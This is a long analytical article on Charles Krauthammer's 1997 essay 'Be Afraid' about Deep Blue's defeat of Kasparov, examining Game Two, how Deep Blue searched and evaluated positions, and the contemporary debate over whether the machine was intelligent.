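# Charles Krauthammer's "Be Afraid" (1997) and its argument from Deep Blue to machine intelligence

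## The essay and its argument

*Be Afraid* is an essay on machine intelligence by the American political columnist Charles Krauthammer, published in the conservative magazine The Weekly Standard on 26 May 1997. Fifteen days earlier, the IBM chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Krauthammer argued that one game of the match gave a first glimpse of real intelligence in a machine, that this intelligence came from very fast calculation alone, and that people had reason to fear what would follow.

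Krauthammer (1950–2018) came to journalism from medicine. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' *In memoriam* (2018), he took his M.D. at Harvard in 1975, served as chief resident in psychiatry at Massachusetts General Hospital, and wrote speeches for Vice President Walter Mondale before becoming a syndicated columnist with The Washington Post. He won the 1987 Pulitzer Prize for commentary. He wrote mainly about politics, but he also wrote about chess for most of his career, including, by his own count, one column a year in Time magazine for twenty years. According to Dylan Loeb McClain's New York Times profile, *Political Pundit Whose Passion Is for the Fate of Kings* (2010), he discovered the game at 20, when he played at a friend's house from ten in the evening until five in the morning. He later held a weekly chess club at his house, where about a dozen members played games of five or ten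 minutes a side, as he wrote in *Chess night puts poker to shame* (2002).

Krauthammer was a chess enthusiast but not a master. He entered only one tournament, in 2002, and won $150, which he framed. He told McClain that he was a tactical player who looked for combinations and knockouts, and that he had "never been able to play strategic chess". This matters a little because he built his essay on a strategic game, and at its decisive points the essay relies on what grandmasters said about that game. The essay, whose full headline was "Be Afraid: The Meaning of Deep Blue's Victory", remained one of his favourites.

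### The match and the game that mattered

Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue by four points to two in Philadelphia in February 1996. IBM rebuilt the machine, and the rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 at the Equitable Center in New York. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. The next three games were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match by 3½ to 2½.

Kasparov resigned the last game after 19 moves and less than an hour of play. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer-chess researchers Schaeffer and Plaat describe how, on his seventh move, he advanced a pawn that players normally hold back until a bishop has come out. They thought he had probably mixed up the order of two moves. Krauthammer also saw a lapse of memory, which Deep Blue punished at once using its "opening book", a stored library of opening moves. Kasparov later said he had chosen the dubious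 line on purpose, reasoning that a computer would not sacrifice a knight without a concrete gain. On either account he lost the game in the opening, so Krauthammer set the result of the match aside. He wrote that such blunders were entertaining but not very illuminating, and he found more to learn from Game Two, played a week earlier on 4 May.

To follow what he saw there, a reader needs two terms from computer chess. Brute-force search means choosing a move by examining very many possible continuations instead of a few promising ones. The program plays out sequences of moves to a certain depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player), and assumes that the opponent will always find the most damaging reply. It compares the final positions using an evaluation function, a formula that gives a chess position a score. In Krauthammer's example, a lost queen is a big minus, and bishops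 stuck behind their own pawns are a smaller one. Murray Campbell, whose remarks to the press come up later in the argument, programmed Deep Blue's evaluation function, according to the Computer History Museum's *Murray Campbell, Deep Blue Team Member* (1997).

### What he had already written in 1996

Krauthammer had made much of the same argument in an earlier Time essay on the Philadelphia match. Deep Blue lost that match but won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a game under tournament conditions. Late in that game, with its own king under heavy attack, Deep Blue spent two moves capturing a pawn at the other end of the board. The commentators called one of its moves insane, but it was exactly right, because Deep Blue had calculated every line Kasparov could try and found that it would win one move before he could.

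Krauthammer attributed this to brute force, putting Deep Blue at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov at two or perhaps three. (The Deep Blue figure fits the 1997 machine better. Schaeffer and Plaat report IBM's statement that the rebuilt machine examined roughly 200 million positions a second and was twice as fast as the year before.) Kasparov had remarked that with Deep Blue quantity had become quality, and Krauthammer compared this to biology. Squid and lemmings have firing neurons too, he argued, but enough neurons in the right array, as in humans, produce a thought. He wrote that Deep Blue had not reached consciousness, though "one day we will be tempted to ask him", but that it had already done alchemy.

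Krauthammer's first essay, from 1996, already contained the idea that enough calculation turns into something else, the comparison with neurons and the word "alchemy". It still left strategy to humans. A top player could intuit the general shape of a game twenty moves ahead, while the machine could calculate everything within ten or fifteen moves but nothing beyond that. Krauthammer expected more computing power to close the gap by letting the machine calculate farther ahead than Kasparov could intuit.

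Game Two seemed different to Krauthammer. The machine had won in a closed position, where the pieces are locked behind their pawns and there is little to capture or calculate. Computers were supposed to be helpless in such positions. The win made him think less of the Philadelphia game, which he now saw as only a tactical triumph. He also used Alan Turing, whom the Time essay doesn't mention, to explain what such a win meant.

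Krauthammer's fear also changed. In 1996 he called the alchemy "scary", "at least to me", and gave nearly the last word to his ten-year-old son, who was rooting for the computer. In 1997 he told readers to be afraid, now of a future kind of being rather than the loss of a chess title. He still held this view of the match in *Computers prove they're not human — yet, anyway* (2003), a column on a later contest between Kasparov and a computer, where he wrote that the 1997 defeat had been frightening less because the computer won than because of how it won.

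### The seven steps

Krauthammer did not number his points, and he moves between them with jokes and asides. In order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Computers only calculate. They do not reason or think, in chess or anywhere else. Deep Blue ran through chains of the form "if I do A and he does B" 200 million times a second, which in the three minutes or so available for a move comes to 36 billion outcomes. Krauthammer contrasts this with "artificial intelligence", by which he means at this point a rival method: getting a machine to emulate human thinking by teaching it discrimination and pattern recognition. That method, he says, had been a bust at chess. IBM drew the same line. Its own list of questions and answers about the match, as *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, a posting to an academic discussion list, quotes it, answers the question whether Deep Blue uses artificial intelligence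 with a short "no" and then a long "no". Later in the essay Krauthammer uses the same term for a result, the appearance of intelligence by whatever method, and in that sense he says that Deep Blue had it.

2. In Game Two, calculation produced play that looked human. Kasparov had steered the game into a closed position on purpose, since a player there lives by judgement and feel, and computers with no tactics to work on had tended to drift. Deep Blue did not drift. It squeezed him slowly until he resigned. The evidence for the human look of the play is testimony. Grandmasters said that, had they not known who was playing, they would have imagined Kasparov facing one of the great human players, maybe even himself. One commentator, when somebody asked him where Kasparov had gone wrong, said he did not know. Kasparov was unnerved enough to talk of a "hand of God", a hint that people at IBM had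 interfered; Krauthammer adds that there was no evidence of it. Two specialists had the same impression of the game: Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that if anyone used it for a Turing test, few would pick out the computer as the player of the white pieces.

3. By Turing's standard only the output counts, so the machine passed a Turing test for chess. The test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaces the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator puts written questions to two hidden players, one of them a machine, and tries to tell which is which; the machine does well if the interrogator goes wrong about as often as when both players are human. Krauthammer draws from this the principle that what happens inside the box is irrelevant, for the machine and for the human alike. If nobody can tell the two apart, there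 is no logical ground for denying the machine intelligence. He grants that Deep Blue passed "for chess only, a very big caveat", and that chess is a closed logical system. Turing's own game had no such limit. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and the solution to a chess problem, and he chose the question-and-answer form because it could bring in almost any field of human endeavour. Krauthammer's reply to his own caveat is that nobody had been sure a machine would pass even the limited version.

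4. Nobody had tried to imitate human thought, so other abilities may also turn up unplanned. Krauthammer quotes Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, who said that the team had devoted no effort to emulating human thinking and that the machine played "through sheer speed of calculation". The humanlike play was therefore an accident, and the accident is his main reason for thinking that what happened in chess could happen elsewhere. If strategy can come out of a device built for tactics, and intuition out of arithmetic, then nobody has to understand an ability in order to produce it; enough speed and power may do. He hedges this with "or so it seems", and takes the hedge back in the next sentence, since according to Turing "what seems is what counts".

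5. Brains produced thought and consciousness from firing neurons, so silicon could too. Unless a little man sits inside the skull and directs operations, Kasparov's feel for a position is a sequence of electrical and chemical events, as is everyone's self-awareness. These capacities arose gradually as nervous systems grew larger and more complex, with no break in the laws of nature along the way. Then what carbon has done, sufficiently complex machines could in principle do. Krauthammer extends the argument to free will by way of chaos theory: in a complex enough system nobody can predict the final event, and when that event is a human action, people call the unpredictability behind it free will. If that came out of carbon, he asks again, why not out of silicon?

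6. The builders could not fully explain the machine's moves. This was for Krauthammer the scariest moment of the match. Asked about a particular move, Campbell answered that the system searches many billions of possibilities, and that one can look at various lines and get some ideas but "never know for sure" why it did what it did. Krauthammer's own example is the 23rd move of Game Two, when Deep Blue repositioned its king's rook. Nor would the machine necessarily repeat the move in a replay. It had 32 computer nodes with 16 co-processors each, and small differences in the order in which they exchanged results could lead to a different choice. He is careful about how much this shows. The team knew all the rules, equations and algorithms, and the variation was "not, of course, free will". He calls it a form of contingency, a leap beyond the pocket calculator that gives 42 every time for 7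 times 6. From there he goes on to predict that the creation will grow beyond human control and even human understanding. Neither half of the observation would have surprised Turing, who in 1950 expressly wished to allow for machines whose engineers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, and who noted that people sometimes credit a computer containing a random element with free will, a phrase he would not use himself.

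7. A machine that reasons but feels nothing would be more frightening than one like us. Here Krauthammer answers sceptics who grant that machines may acquire subtlety, strategy and even consciousness but deny that they could ever feel pain, guilt or joy. He suspects that the sceptics are right. This requires him to separate consciousness, by which he mostly means self-awareness, from feeling, the experience a person has when a pin goes into a finger. A machine with the first and without the second would not be a copy of a human being. It would be a new kind of creature, superior in logic and perhaps possessed of a will, that lacked the emotions which humanize human beings. The two words of the title follow directly.

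### Fact, philosophy and forecast

These steps need different kinds of support. Four of their claims are factual and can be checked against the builders' records and the moves of the games: that Deep Blue did nothing but calculate, that it won a closed game in a style strong players took for human, that nobody on the team had tried to reproduce human thinking, and that the team could not say exactly why the machine chose a given move. The second claim is less clear-cut because "human" was a judgement by observers, but records can show whether they made that judgement and about which moves.

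The essay's argument becomes philosophical when it turns to Turing. Inspecting Deep Blue could not establish that output is all that matters in judging intelligence; a reader can only accept that standard or argue against it. The same is true of the essay's claims that silicon could in principle do whatever neurons can, that free will amounts to unpredictability, and, in the last step, that a mind without feeling is worse than a mind with it.

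In the rest of the argument, Krauthammer predicted that further abilities would emerge from computing power, as chess strategy had, that machines would outgrow their makers' understanding and control, and that they would eventually become self-aware. He treated only the timing as uncertain. He wrote that it was "a very long way" from a chess game to such creatures, and allowed perhaps decades for a more general intelligence, one that handles many different kinds of task, and perhaps a few centuries for self-awareness and an autonomous will.

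Much of the essay's argument doesn't depend on chess. The argument from neurons would be just as strong if Deep Blue had lost, and Krauthammer first made it after a match that Kasparov won. Game Two adds an example of an ability that people had thought unique to humans emerging from calculation alone, without anyone aiming for it. If Deep Blue's play involved more than calculation, or if someone at IBM had been aiming for exactly this kind of play, the essay loses its only example of a machine that supports the step from chess to other abilities.

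## How Deep Blue won Game Two

Deep Blue's three programmers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, published an account of the machine five years after the match. *Deep Blue* (2002) describes the search, the hardware and the evaluation function, which scores positions, in enough detail to test what Krauthammer wrote about them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips, had already described them and the team's goals in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). The machine did search on an enormous scale, as Krauthammer said. But between the two matches the team spent most of its time on the evaluation function, and that work directly affected Game Two.

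### One move through the machine

In 1997 Deep Blue ran on 30 IBM workstations joined by a fast network. Each workstation controlled 16 chess chips, 480 in total. Hsu describes how this system handles a 12-ply search. One workstation, the master, searches the first four plies in software, which produces about a thousand positions. All 30 workstations then search four plies deeper from these positions, which produces about a million. The chips search the last four plies.

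At the end of each line, a chip plays out any remaining captures before it scores the position. Otherwise the score could be badly wrong, for example when a queen has just taken a pawn and the opponent can take the queen back. The chip first runs a fast evaluation, which takes a single clock cycle and adds up the large, easy items, such as the value of each piece on its square. If the result is close enough to matter, a slower evaluation goes across the board column by column and scores king safety, pins, pawn structure and many other features. At realistic depths, about 15 percent of positions needed the slower evaluation.

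Deep Blue then passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for Deep Blue, and the master plays the move with the best resulting score. Krauthammer mistakenly wrote that the machine "chooses the one in 36 billion that has the highest number", but a program that did so would aim for the position in which its opponent had blundered most.

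He also left out alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that all strong programs used. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move without changing the result of the search. Hsu estimates that, for a search of Deep Blue's size, this reduces the work by a factor of up to 40 billion if the program looks at the best moves first.

Krauthammer's figure of 36 billion positions per move, equivalent to 200 million a second for three minutes, is near Hsu's "close to 40 billion". But the team measured an average of 126 million a second in the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. The error makes little difference to the argument.

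Deep Blue's full-width search, which covered every line except those it could safely prune, reached 12.2 plies on average, or about six moves by each side. Krauthammer had credited the slower 1996 machine with omniscience 10 to 15 moves ahead. Even the 1997 machine searched that far only along forcing lines, where checks, captures and threats leave few sensible replies. The software followed those lines to about 40 plies.

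Krauthammer made two smaller errors about the equipment. He counted 32 computers instead of 30, and he wrote that Deep Blue held in memory every opening of every recorded grandmaster game, when its opening book contained about 4,000 positions. Deep Blue also used statistics from a database of 700,000 games to help choose moves, but these did not amount to a memory of every opening.

### What the team added after 1996

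Kasparov and Deep Blue were level after four games in Philadelphia. Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and, by Hsu's account, won the last two games easily. Hsu concluded that "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice." For the rematch, he designed a new chip that put chess knowledge ahead of speed, fitting in as much knowledge as possible in a form the team could adjust from software. Hsu estimated that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead.

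The evaluation function grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. A feature is something about a position that the machine can recognise, such as a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns on it), and each has a weight that determines how much it counts. The programmers set most of the weights by hand, with help from grandmasters. They also changed weights between games during the 1997 match.

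In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu says that a grandmaster helped the team by playing the machine daily, taking moves back and trying again until he found a bad move that the machine would repeat. The team also compared the machine's choices with grandmasters' moves. Where the two disagreed badly, the programmers looked for the reason, and sometimes they had to split one chess concept into several.

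Joe Hoane fetched Hsu to see a problem with rooks that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was showing the team. Beginners learn to put a rook on an open file and then, if they can, a second rook behind it. But the opponent can usually put a rook there too and exchange them all off, which leaves the file worthless. Benjamin explained that it can be better to keep the file closed, line up the pieces behind one's own pawn, and open the file only when the moment is right. Hsu built a bonus for this into the chip.

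The 2002 paper describes the same idea as a rule about pawns. A pawn in front of a rook normally blocks it, but if the pawn can capture something on an adjacent file, it can move out of the way. Deep Blue therefore gave such a rook part of the credit it would have had on an open file. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu call this feature critical in Game Two.

### The rooks on the a-file

Chess players letter the columns, called files, from a to h and number the rows from 1 to 8, with White's pieces starting on rows 1 and 2. From move 19 Deep Blue, playing White, had a pawn on a4 that could capture Kasparov's pawn on b5. By move 25 both white rooks stood behind that pawn. Deep Blue left the a-file closed until move 36, when it captured the b5 pawn (written 36.axb5). By move 41 its queen and a rook had moved up the file into Kasparov's position.

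Hsu describes the game the same way in the oral history. Deep Blue lined up its pieces on a file that wasn't open yet, and Kasparov had to "defend, defend, defend" because only the machine could choose when to open it. Krauthammer called this being "imperceptibly squeezed to death by a machine that got the 'feel' of the position". Much of that feel came from Benjamin's advice, which Hsu had encoded as a number on a chip.

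This probably also helps explain 23.Rec1, the rook move that Krauthammer offered as his example of the inexplicable and compared to Adam's eating the apple. The rook went from e1 to c1 at move 23, and from c1 to a1 at move 25, where it completed the line-up on the a-file. The manoeuvre takes five plies, well inside the 12 that Deep Blue searched in full. This is an inference from the moves, since Hsu discusses the line-up in general and not move 23. The feature also doesn't apply to the rook's stop on c1, because White's pawn on c3 had nothing to capture. The Independent's *Chess* column found a more immediate purpose for the move, a threat to push the c-pawn to c4 and open the position, which Kasparov stopped at once by putting his own pawn there. Either way, a chess player can give a sensible reason for the move.

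Benjamin's part in the game also qualifies Hoane's remark that the team had devoted no effort to emulating human thought. Hoane was right about the method, since nobody had tried to make Deep Blue reason like a grandmaster. But the team had worked hard to make it score positions by what grandmasters value, and Hoane himself had called Hsu in to see one of the lessons. So Krauthammer's claim that the team had built "a machine that does nothing but calculation" fails in the sense his argument needs. Applying a bonus is still arithmetic, but the strategy in Game Two was not an accident, because the team had tried to produce it.

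Speed still mattered a good deal. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that search and knowledge reinforce each other: a program that knows only that capturing pieces is good will discover, if it looks far enough ahead, that pinning and trapping them are good too. The bonus made Deep Blue favour the closed file, but the machine had to work out by searching how to hold the rest of the board for eleven moves and when to open the file. Krauthammer was right that calculation can produce play that looks like judgement. But Game Two is poor evidence that it does so without built-in chess knowledge, and Hsu says the team had stopped believing that it does by the time they were trying to beat Kasparov.

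### Moves 36 and 37

The moves that upset Kasparov came when the file opened. At move 36, the obvious choice was to move the queen to b6 and win pawns, and a chess column in The Independent noted that the grandmasters watching expected it. The grandmaster John Nunn worked out that White would win two pawns, but Black would push his e-pawn from e5 to e4, giving his queen and bishop room to counterattack. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns on the a-file and then played 37.Be4, placing its bishop directly in front of the e-pawn. Nunn called this a cruel move. He pointed out that most computers would have taken the pawns, and asked whether very deep analysis or "some subtle programming" explained the choice.

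Kasparov suspected human involvement, and *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reports the allegation that a grandmaster had been behind the play. Soon after the match, Kasparov wrote in *Time* that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" and that no other program could yet evaluate the position correctly.

Later computer analysis provides a good check on this, at least for 37.Be4. In the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, Corbit posted very long computer analyses that chose both of Deep Blue's moves. Another contributor ran Stockfish 14.1, a far stronger program than any of 1997, on the position before move 37. It rated White 2.28 pawns ahead after 37.Be4 but only 0.64 ahead after the queen move to b6, and it rated the immediate exchange of rooks as equal. A third contributor tried Rebel 8.0, a home computer program released in 1996, which found 37.Be4 after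 an hour, though he did not know how long that would have taken on a computer of the period. Still, Kasparov seems to have been wrong about other programs, perhaps because he knew Fritz best. Fritz was notorious for grabbing pawns, and the contributor's copy of an old version did not find the move.

The evidence on 36.axb5 is more mixed. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, estimated from IBM's logs that Deep Blue had spent almost seven minutes on the move and examined perhaps 55 billion positions. He ran two strong programs of the time for one and two days, and both still preferred the queen move after examining more positions than that. By 2015 three leading programs all chose 36.axb5, and one of them, Komodo 8, needed only 686 million positions, about an eightieth of Mader's figure for Deep Blue. So the number of positions examined can't determine whether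 a program finds the move. How the program searches and evaluates positions matters at least as much. Silver adds that the choice was less important than it looked, because the queen move was also strong if White followed it with the bishop move to e4 instead of taking pawns.

These moves also count against Krauthammer's description of the game as "drained of tactics", though it fits the long manoeuvring phase well enough. Deep Blue found its most admired "human" move in the kind of position where deep calculation helps most. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu used the position before move 37 as an example of forcing tactics in their 2002 paper, and by Stockfish's scores, one move kept a large advantage while some natural alternatives lost all of it.

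### The suspicion and the logs

Kasparov wanted to see the logs, the machine's printed record of its calculations during the game. According to Mader, IBM published them about three years later, long after it had taken the machine apart. This did little to reassure people who were already suspicious. In a comment under Silver's article, Benjamin attributed the delay to indifference and said that IBM had given him copies in 1997. He also said the logs showed that every move the machine played was its preferred choice just before it played it. Another reader objected that someone could have edited the logs, and that only a repeat demonstration on the same machine would have settled the matter.

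A repeat might not have settled the question, because Deep Blue did not always choose the same move twice. Better evidence is that other programs find the same moves without a grandmaster's help. Kasparov eventually accepted this. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), quoted by a contributor to Corbit's thread, he wrote that he had been wrong on what mattered most and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. He called the moves "unique only for the time" and said his laptop now chose 37.Be4 in less than ten seconds. The help Deep Blue had from grandmasters came in the months before Game Two, with IBM's open support.

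### The missed draw

Krauthammer reported that one grandmaster commentator could not say where Kasparov had gone wrong. Others answered within hours of the game that he had resigned too early. After Deep Blue's last move, 45.Ra6, Kasparov could have moved his queen to e3, giving up his bishop for active play against the white king. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists a newsgroup message from the same day, 4 May, titled "Kasparov misses a draw with Qe3!". Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, wrote in The Spectator on 17 May that the resignation was unnecessary and that Kasparov had let the machine's calculating ability awe him. Krauthammer's essay appeared nine days later and doesn't mention the draw.

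It took longer to establish whether the position was a draw. One participant in Corbit's thread remembered several people running every computer they had through the night before they were convinced. Another, Uri Blass, was never convinced, and gave a line in which he thought White kept the advantage. In 2017 Tsvetkov, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, played the position out as White against two opponents, with help from modern programs and the right to take moves back. Both games followed Blass's line and ended in draws. Tsvetkov still insisted that White wins about 90 percent of the possible continuations, but the position is still a draw if Black can choose the others. The draw is very likely sound, though nobody in these discussions proved it. The same analysis found better moves for White at move 45, including a simple exchange of queens.

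The game that persuaded Krauthammer of the machine's subtlety ended with two mistakes. Deep Blue probably gave up a winning position, and Kasparov, who trusted its calculation too much, failed to notice and resigned. The earlier squeeze is still just as impressive, but the resignation is weaker evidence of how completely the machine had outplayed him.

### What the builders could explain

In *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov blamed the moves of Game Two for the loss of his composure. First-hand accounts give little support to the popular story that his awe began in Game One, when a bug made Deep Blue play a meaningless move and he took it for a sign of great depth. Hsu did tell the Computer History Museum about a fault in Game One, but it was a different kind. Shortly before the match, the team had raised the weights for king safety so far that the scores hit a ceiling, and the machine could no longer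 tell a very bad position for the king from an extremely bad one. As a result, it gave away pawn cover in front of its own king. Hsu remembered that this annoyed Kasparov.

Hsu's story is more useful as a test of Krauthammer's claim that Deep Blue's makers no longer understood the machine. In it, Deep Blue did something odd, and one of its makers could say which part of the evaluation had caused it. The team could also explain why Deep Blue tended to keep rooks behind a pawn that could capture.

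Campbell's remark about never knowing "for sure" concerned only the exact reason for one particular move. To find that reason, someone would have had to work back through billions of positions and see which scores had decided the move. The logs recorded the preferred line but not the comparisons behind it. The 2002 paper also confirms Krauthammer's point that the machine might play differently on a second try, because the search was non-deterministic. For a single move, then, Campbell's "impossible" was close to true in practice, although he immediately explained that he meant "It takes forever."

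## The dispute over whether Deep Blue was intelligent

People had been arguing about Deep Blue for weeks when Krauthammer's essay appeared. Saletan (1997) had ranked twenty reactions to the match for the online magazine Slate, beginning with the one he thought crudest, that computers were conquering us. Later that year van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, sorted the commentators into alarmists, who saw Deep Blue as the vanguard of an army of superhuman minds, and deflationists, who saw an overgrown cash register. Krauthammer was an alarmist, though he thought such minds might be centuries away. The critics discussed here were not answering him in particular, since some published before he did and the later ones don't mention his essay. Jonathan Last, who did mention it in *Watson. HAL. A.I* (2011), thought it might be the best piece written about the match.

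### Calculation and thought

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in Time before the last game that Deep Blue's chess was not evidence of a mind. People need their minds to do arithmetic, he wrote, but when a calculator does it, we conclude that arithmetic doesn't require a mind, not that the calculator has one. He thought Deep Blue had shown the same about chess, and that it played for the same reason a toaster toasts, because somebody had designed it to.

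If everyone believes that good chess requires a mind and a machine then plays good chess, either the machine has a mind or the belief was wrong, and no move in any game can settle which. Gelernter concluded that the belief was wrong because he found it absurd to credit a mind to an object that "wants nothing, fears nothing, enjoys nothing". His argument therefore depends mainly on a claim about wants and feelings rather than on the calculator, and a reader who thinks that something could be intelligent without them has no reason to accept his conclusion.

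IBM agreed with Gelernter, at least in public. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (Taylor and Bringsjord, 1997), a pair of postings to an academic discussion list, reproduces much of the company's answer to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. IBM said that earlier programs that tried to mimic human thinking weren't very good at it, and that Deep Blue was less "intelligent" than the stupidest person. But in the same answer, IBM likened the machine to a "turbocharged 'expert system'", a program that applies specialists' stored knowledge, and said that Kasparov was really playing the ghosts of past grandmasters. Taylor, an AI researcher, called the denial ridiculous. He wrote that his field had worked on chess since the fifties, and that nobody should take the win away now that it had won.

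Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, explained that IBM was wrong to deny that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. IBM had equated the field with the simulation of human thought, but it had always been broader than that. Searching ahead and scoring the results by rules of thumb was one of its earliest techniques, and researchers had developed it largely for problems such as chess. Korf suspected that IBM avoided the term because years of broken promises had damaged its reputation. Krauthammer accepted IBM's denial and used it in his argument, but Deep Blue's success looks much less accidental if chess had been a goal of artificial intelligence for almost fifty years.

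McDermott (1997) gave a better reply to Gelernter in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, a shorter version of which ran in The New York Times on 14 May. McDermott, who taught artificial intelligence, had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He now objected to commentators who said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". They assumed that intelligent behaviour must come from intelligent workings. But explaining intelligence by an intelligent component inside the head leaves that component unexplained. A real explanation has to end in parts that aren't intelligent, as neurons presumably aren't, so the workings of a truly intelligent computer would look as blind as Deep Blue's.

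McDermott asked people who insisted that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second how they knew. Usually they knew only that grandmasters weren't aware of doing so. He agreed that grandmasters probably don't search that way, and suggested that much of their skill might lie in comparing a position with some 10,000 they had studied, though to the player the right one would simply come to mind. If a computer did the same thing, people could see it check all 10,000 and would call it mechanical. Research on chess players fits his guess fairly well. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes how the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that the best of them examined better possibilities than the group just below, but not more of them. Neil Charness followed one player for nine years, from weak amateur to leading Canadian master, and found that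 he knew more chess by the end but searched no more widely.

McDermott's point about neurons is almost the same as the one Krauthammer makes when he rules out a little man in the skull. McDermott uses it to show that a system built from blind parts can be intelligent, which leaves open whether any particular system is. Krauthammer goes further and suggests that enough speed and power may make such a system intelligent. McDermott expects no big breakthroughs, credits progress in chess to many small improvements, and calls Deep Blue only "a 'little bit' intelligent".

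There is a serious rejoinder to both of them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, answering Chinese questions by looking up the characters in a book and copying out the reply. The answers are good, but the man understands none of them. One response is that the whole system understands, as a brain does although no neuron does. Mark Halpern, in *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006), replied that this comparison assumes what it should prove, because everybody already knows that brains think, while whether the room thinks is the thing in dispute. He attributed the intelligence to the people who had earlier written the book.

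Halpern's account fits Joel Benjamin's rook lesson very well, since the understanding in it was Benjamin's, but it fits the timing of the breakthrough in Game Two less well, because Deep Blue had to compute that during the game. Whether that computation counts as intelligence depends partly on how we define the word, but it is poorly described as a book of ready-made answers.

### One skill and the frame problem

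McDermott's own reason for thinking Deep Blue unintelligent was that it could do so little. It could win at chess, but it couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. In 1989, Hoekenga reports, Kasparov declared that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know all about history and literature. He meant this as proof that no computer would ever beat the world champion. Deep Blue beat him eight years later, though it could do none of those other things.

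*Rethinking Deep Blue*, Larson's 1997 guest editorial in the journal Origins & Design, attacks the idea of a Turing test limited to chess. It doesn't name Krauthammer, but it describes his claim in very similar terms. Larson argues that, by that standard, a medical program that matches symptoms to the right prescriptions has passed the test for medicine, yet nobody calls such programs intelligent. He adds that anyone who typed questions to Deep Blue would recognize it as a machine at once, because it would do nothing until given a chess position.

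Some people, including Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, did call such programs intelligent. Simon held that an act is intelligent if people would call it so when a human did it, and he counted good chess and medical diagnosis among his examples. Halpern objects that any moderately complicated tool would meet this standard. McDermott's "little bit" avoids the problem because he thinks intelligence comes in degrees and depends mostly on breadth. But his view gives Krauthammer much less support than he wanted, since a little intelligence in a very small area isn't yet a reason to expect a lot of it elsewhere.

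Larson mainly argued that the step from chess to ordinary life is of a different kind because of the frame problem, which is the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which consequences of an action matter without going through all of them. He borrowed an illustration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first model pulls out the wagon carrying the battery without considering that this brings the bomb out too, and it blows up. Its successor checks every implication of its plan, including whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off before it finishes. Telling the robot to ignore irrelevant facts doesn't help, because it still has to go through them to find out that they are irrelevant.

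Chess has no such problem, because nothing outside the pieces, the squares and the rules can affect the result. Larson got the details wrong when he wrote that Deep Blue had "pre-programmed instructions for every move and position it encounters". Van Gelder estimates that a typical position has about 35 available moves. That gives more than three billion billion ways to play the next twelve plies, and nobody could write instructions for them all. The programmers wrote general rules, and the machine applied them to positions that no one had seen before. But correcting this doesn't remove the objection. Deep Blue could cope with new positions because the rules of chess had already settled what was relevant.

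Van Gelder gave the best answer to Larson, though he conceded quite a lot. He distinguished formal intelligence, which works in closed, well-defined domains such as chess and logic, from common sense, which is needed for questions like "How are you doing?", where the right reply depends on who is asking, in what tone and at what hour. He thought Deep Blue had significant formal intelligence but no common sense. Failing at conversation doesn't cancel an ability to play chess, just as being absent-minded doesn't make a physicist bad at physics. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, drew a practical conclusion from a similar distinction. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he argued that chess was the wrong contest because mathematical operations can in theory exhaust it, and he proposed storytelling instead.

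Krauthammer conceded that his Turing test was restricted to chess, but he didn't mention a second weakness, which is how he ran it. Turing's judge asks the questions and doesn't know which player is the machine. The spectators of Game Two asked nothing and knew from the first move that Deep Blue was playing white, so they could only guess what they would have thought if they hadn't known. A fair test, which Krauthammer doesn't offer, would have been easy to arrange by taking the names off the game, mixing it with games between grandmasters, and asking strong players to pick out the computer.

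Game Two was in one respect a better Turing test than its critics might allow. Kasparov acted rather like an interrogator when he steered for a closed position, and Deep Blue coped. But he also knew he was playing a machine. His shock afterwards shows that it had exceeded his expectations, and Halpern observes that people often take such surprise for evidence of thought. Surprise depends at least as much on the observer's expectations as on what the machine did.

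Even judges who ask questions can be badly wrong. Halpern describes a 1991 contest in Boston in which ten judges conversed by keyboard with six programs and two people. The winning program, which often turned the judges' own words into questions, convinced five of them that it was human. Three judges decided that a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a computer, several of them because she knew too much. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who calls the test "dangerously flawed" in *Why the Deep Blues?*, argued that when a judge can't tell a person from a machine, the reason may be that the person has become more like a machine. A chess columnist at The Independent thought this had happened in the match, which had shown him only that a human could "play like a machine when confronted with the unexpected".

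### What the win taught about thinking

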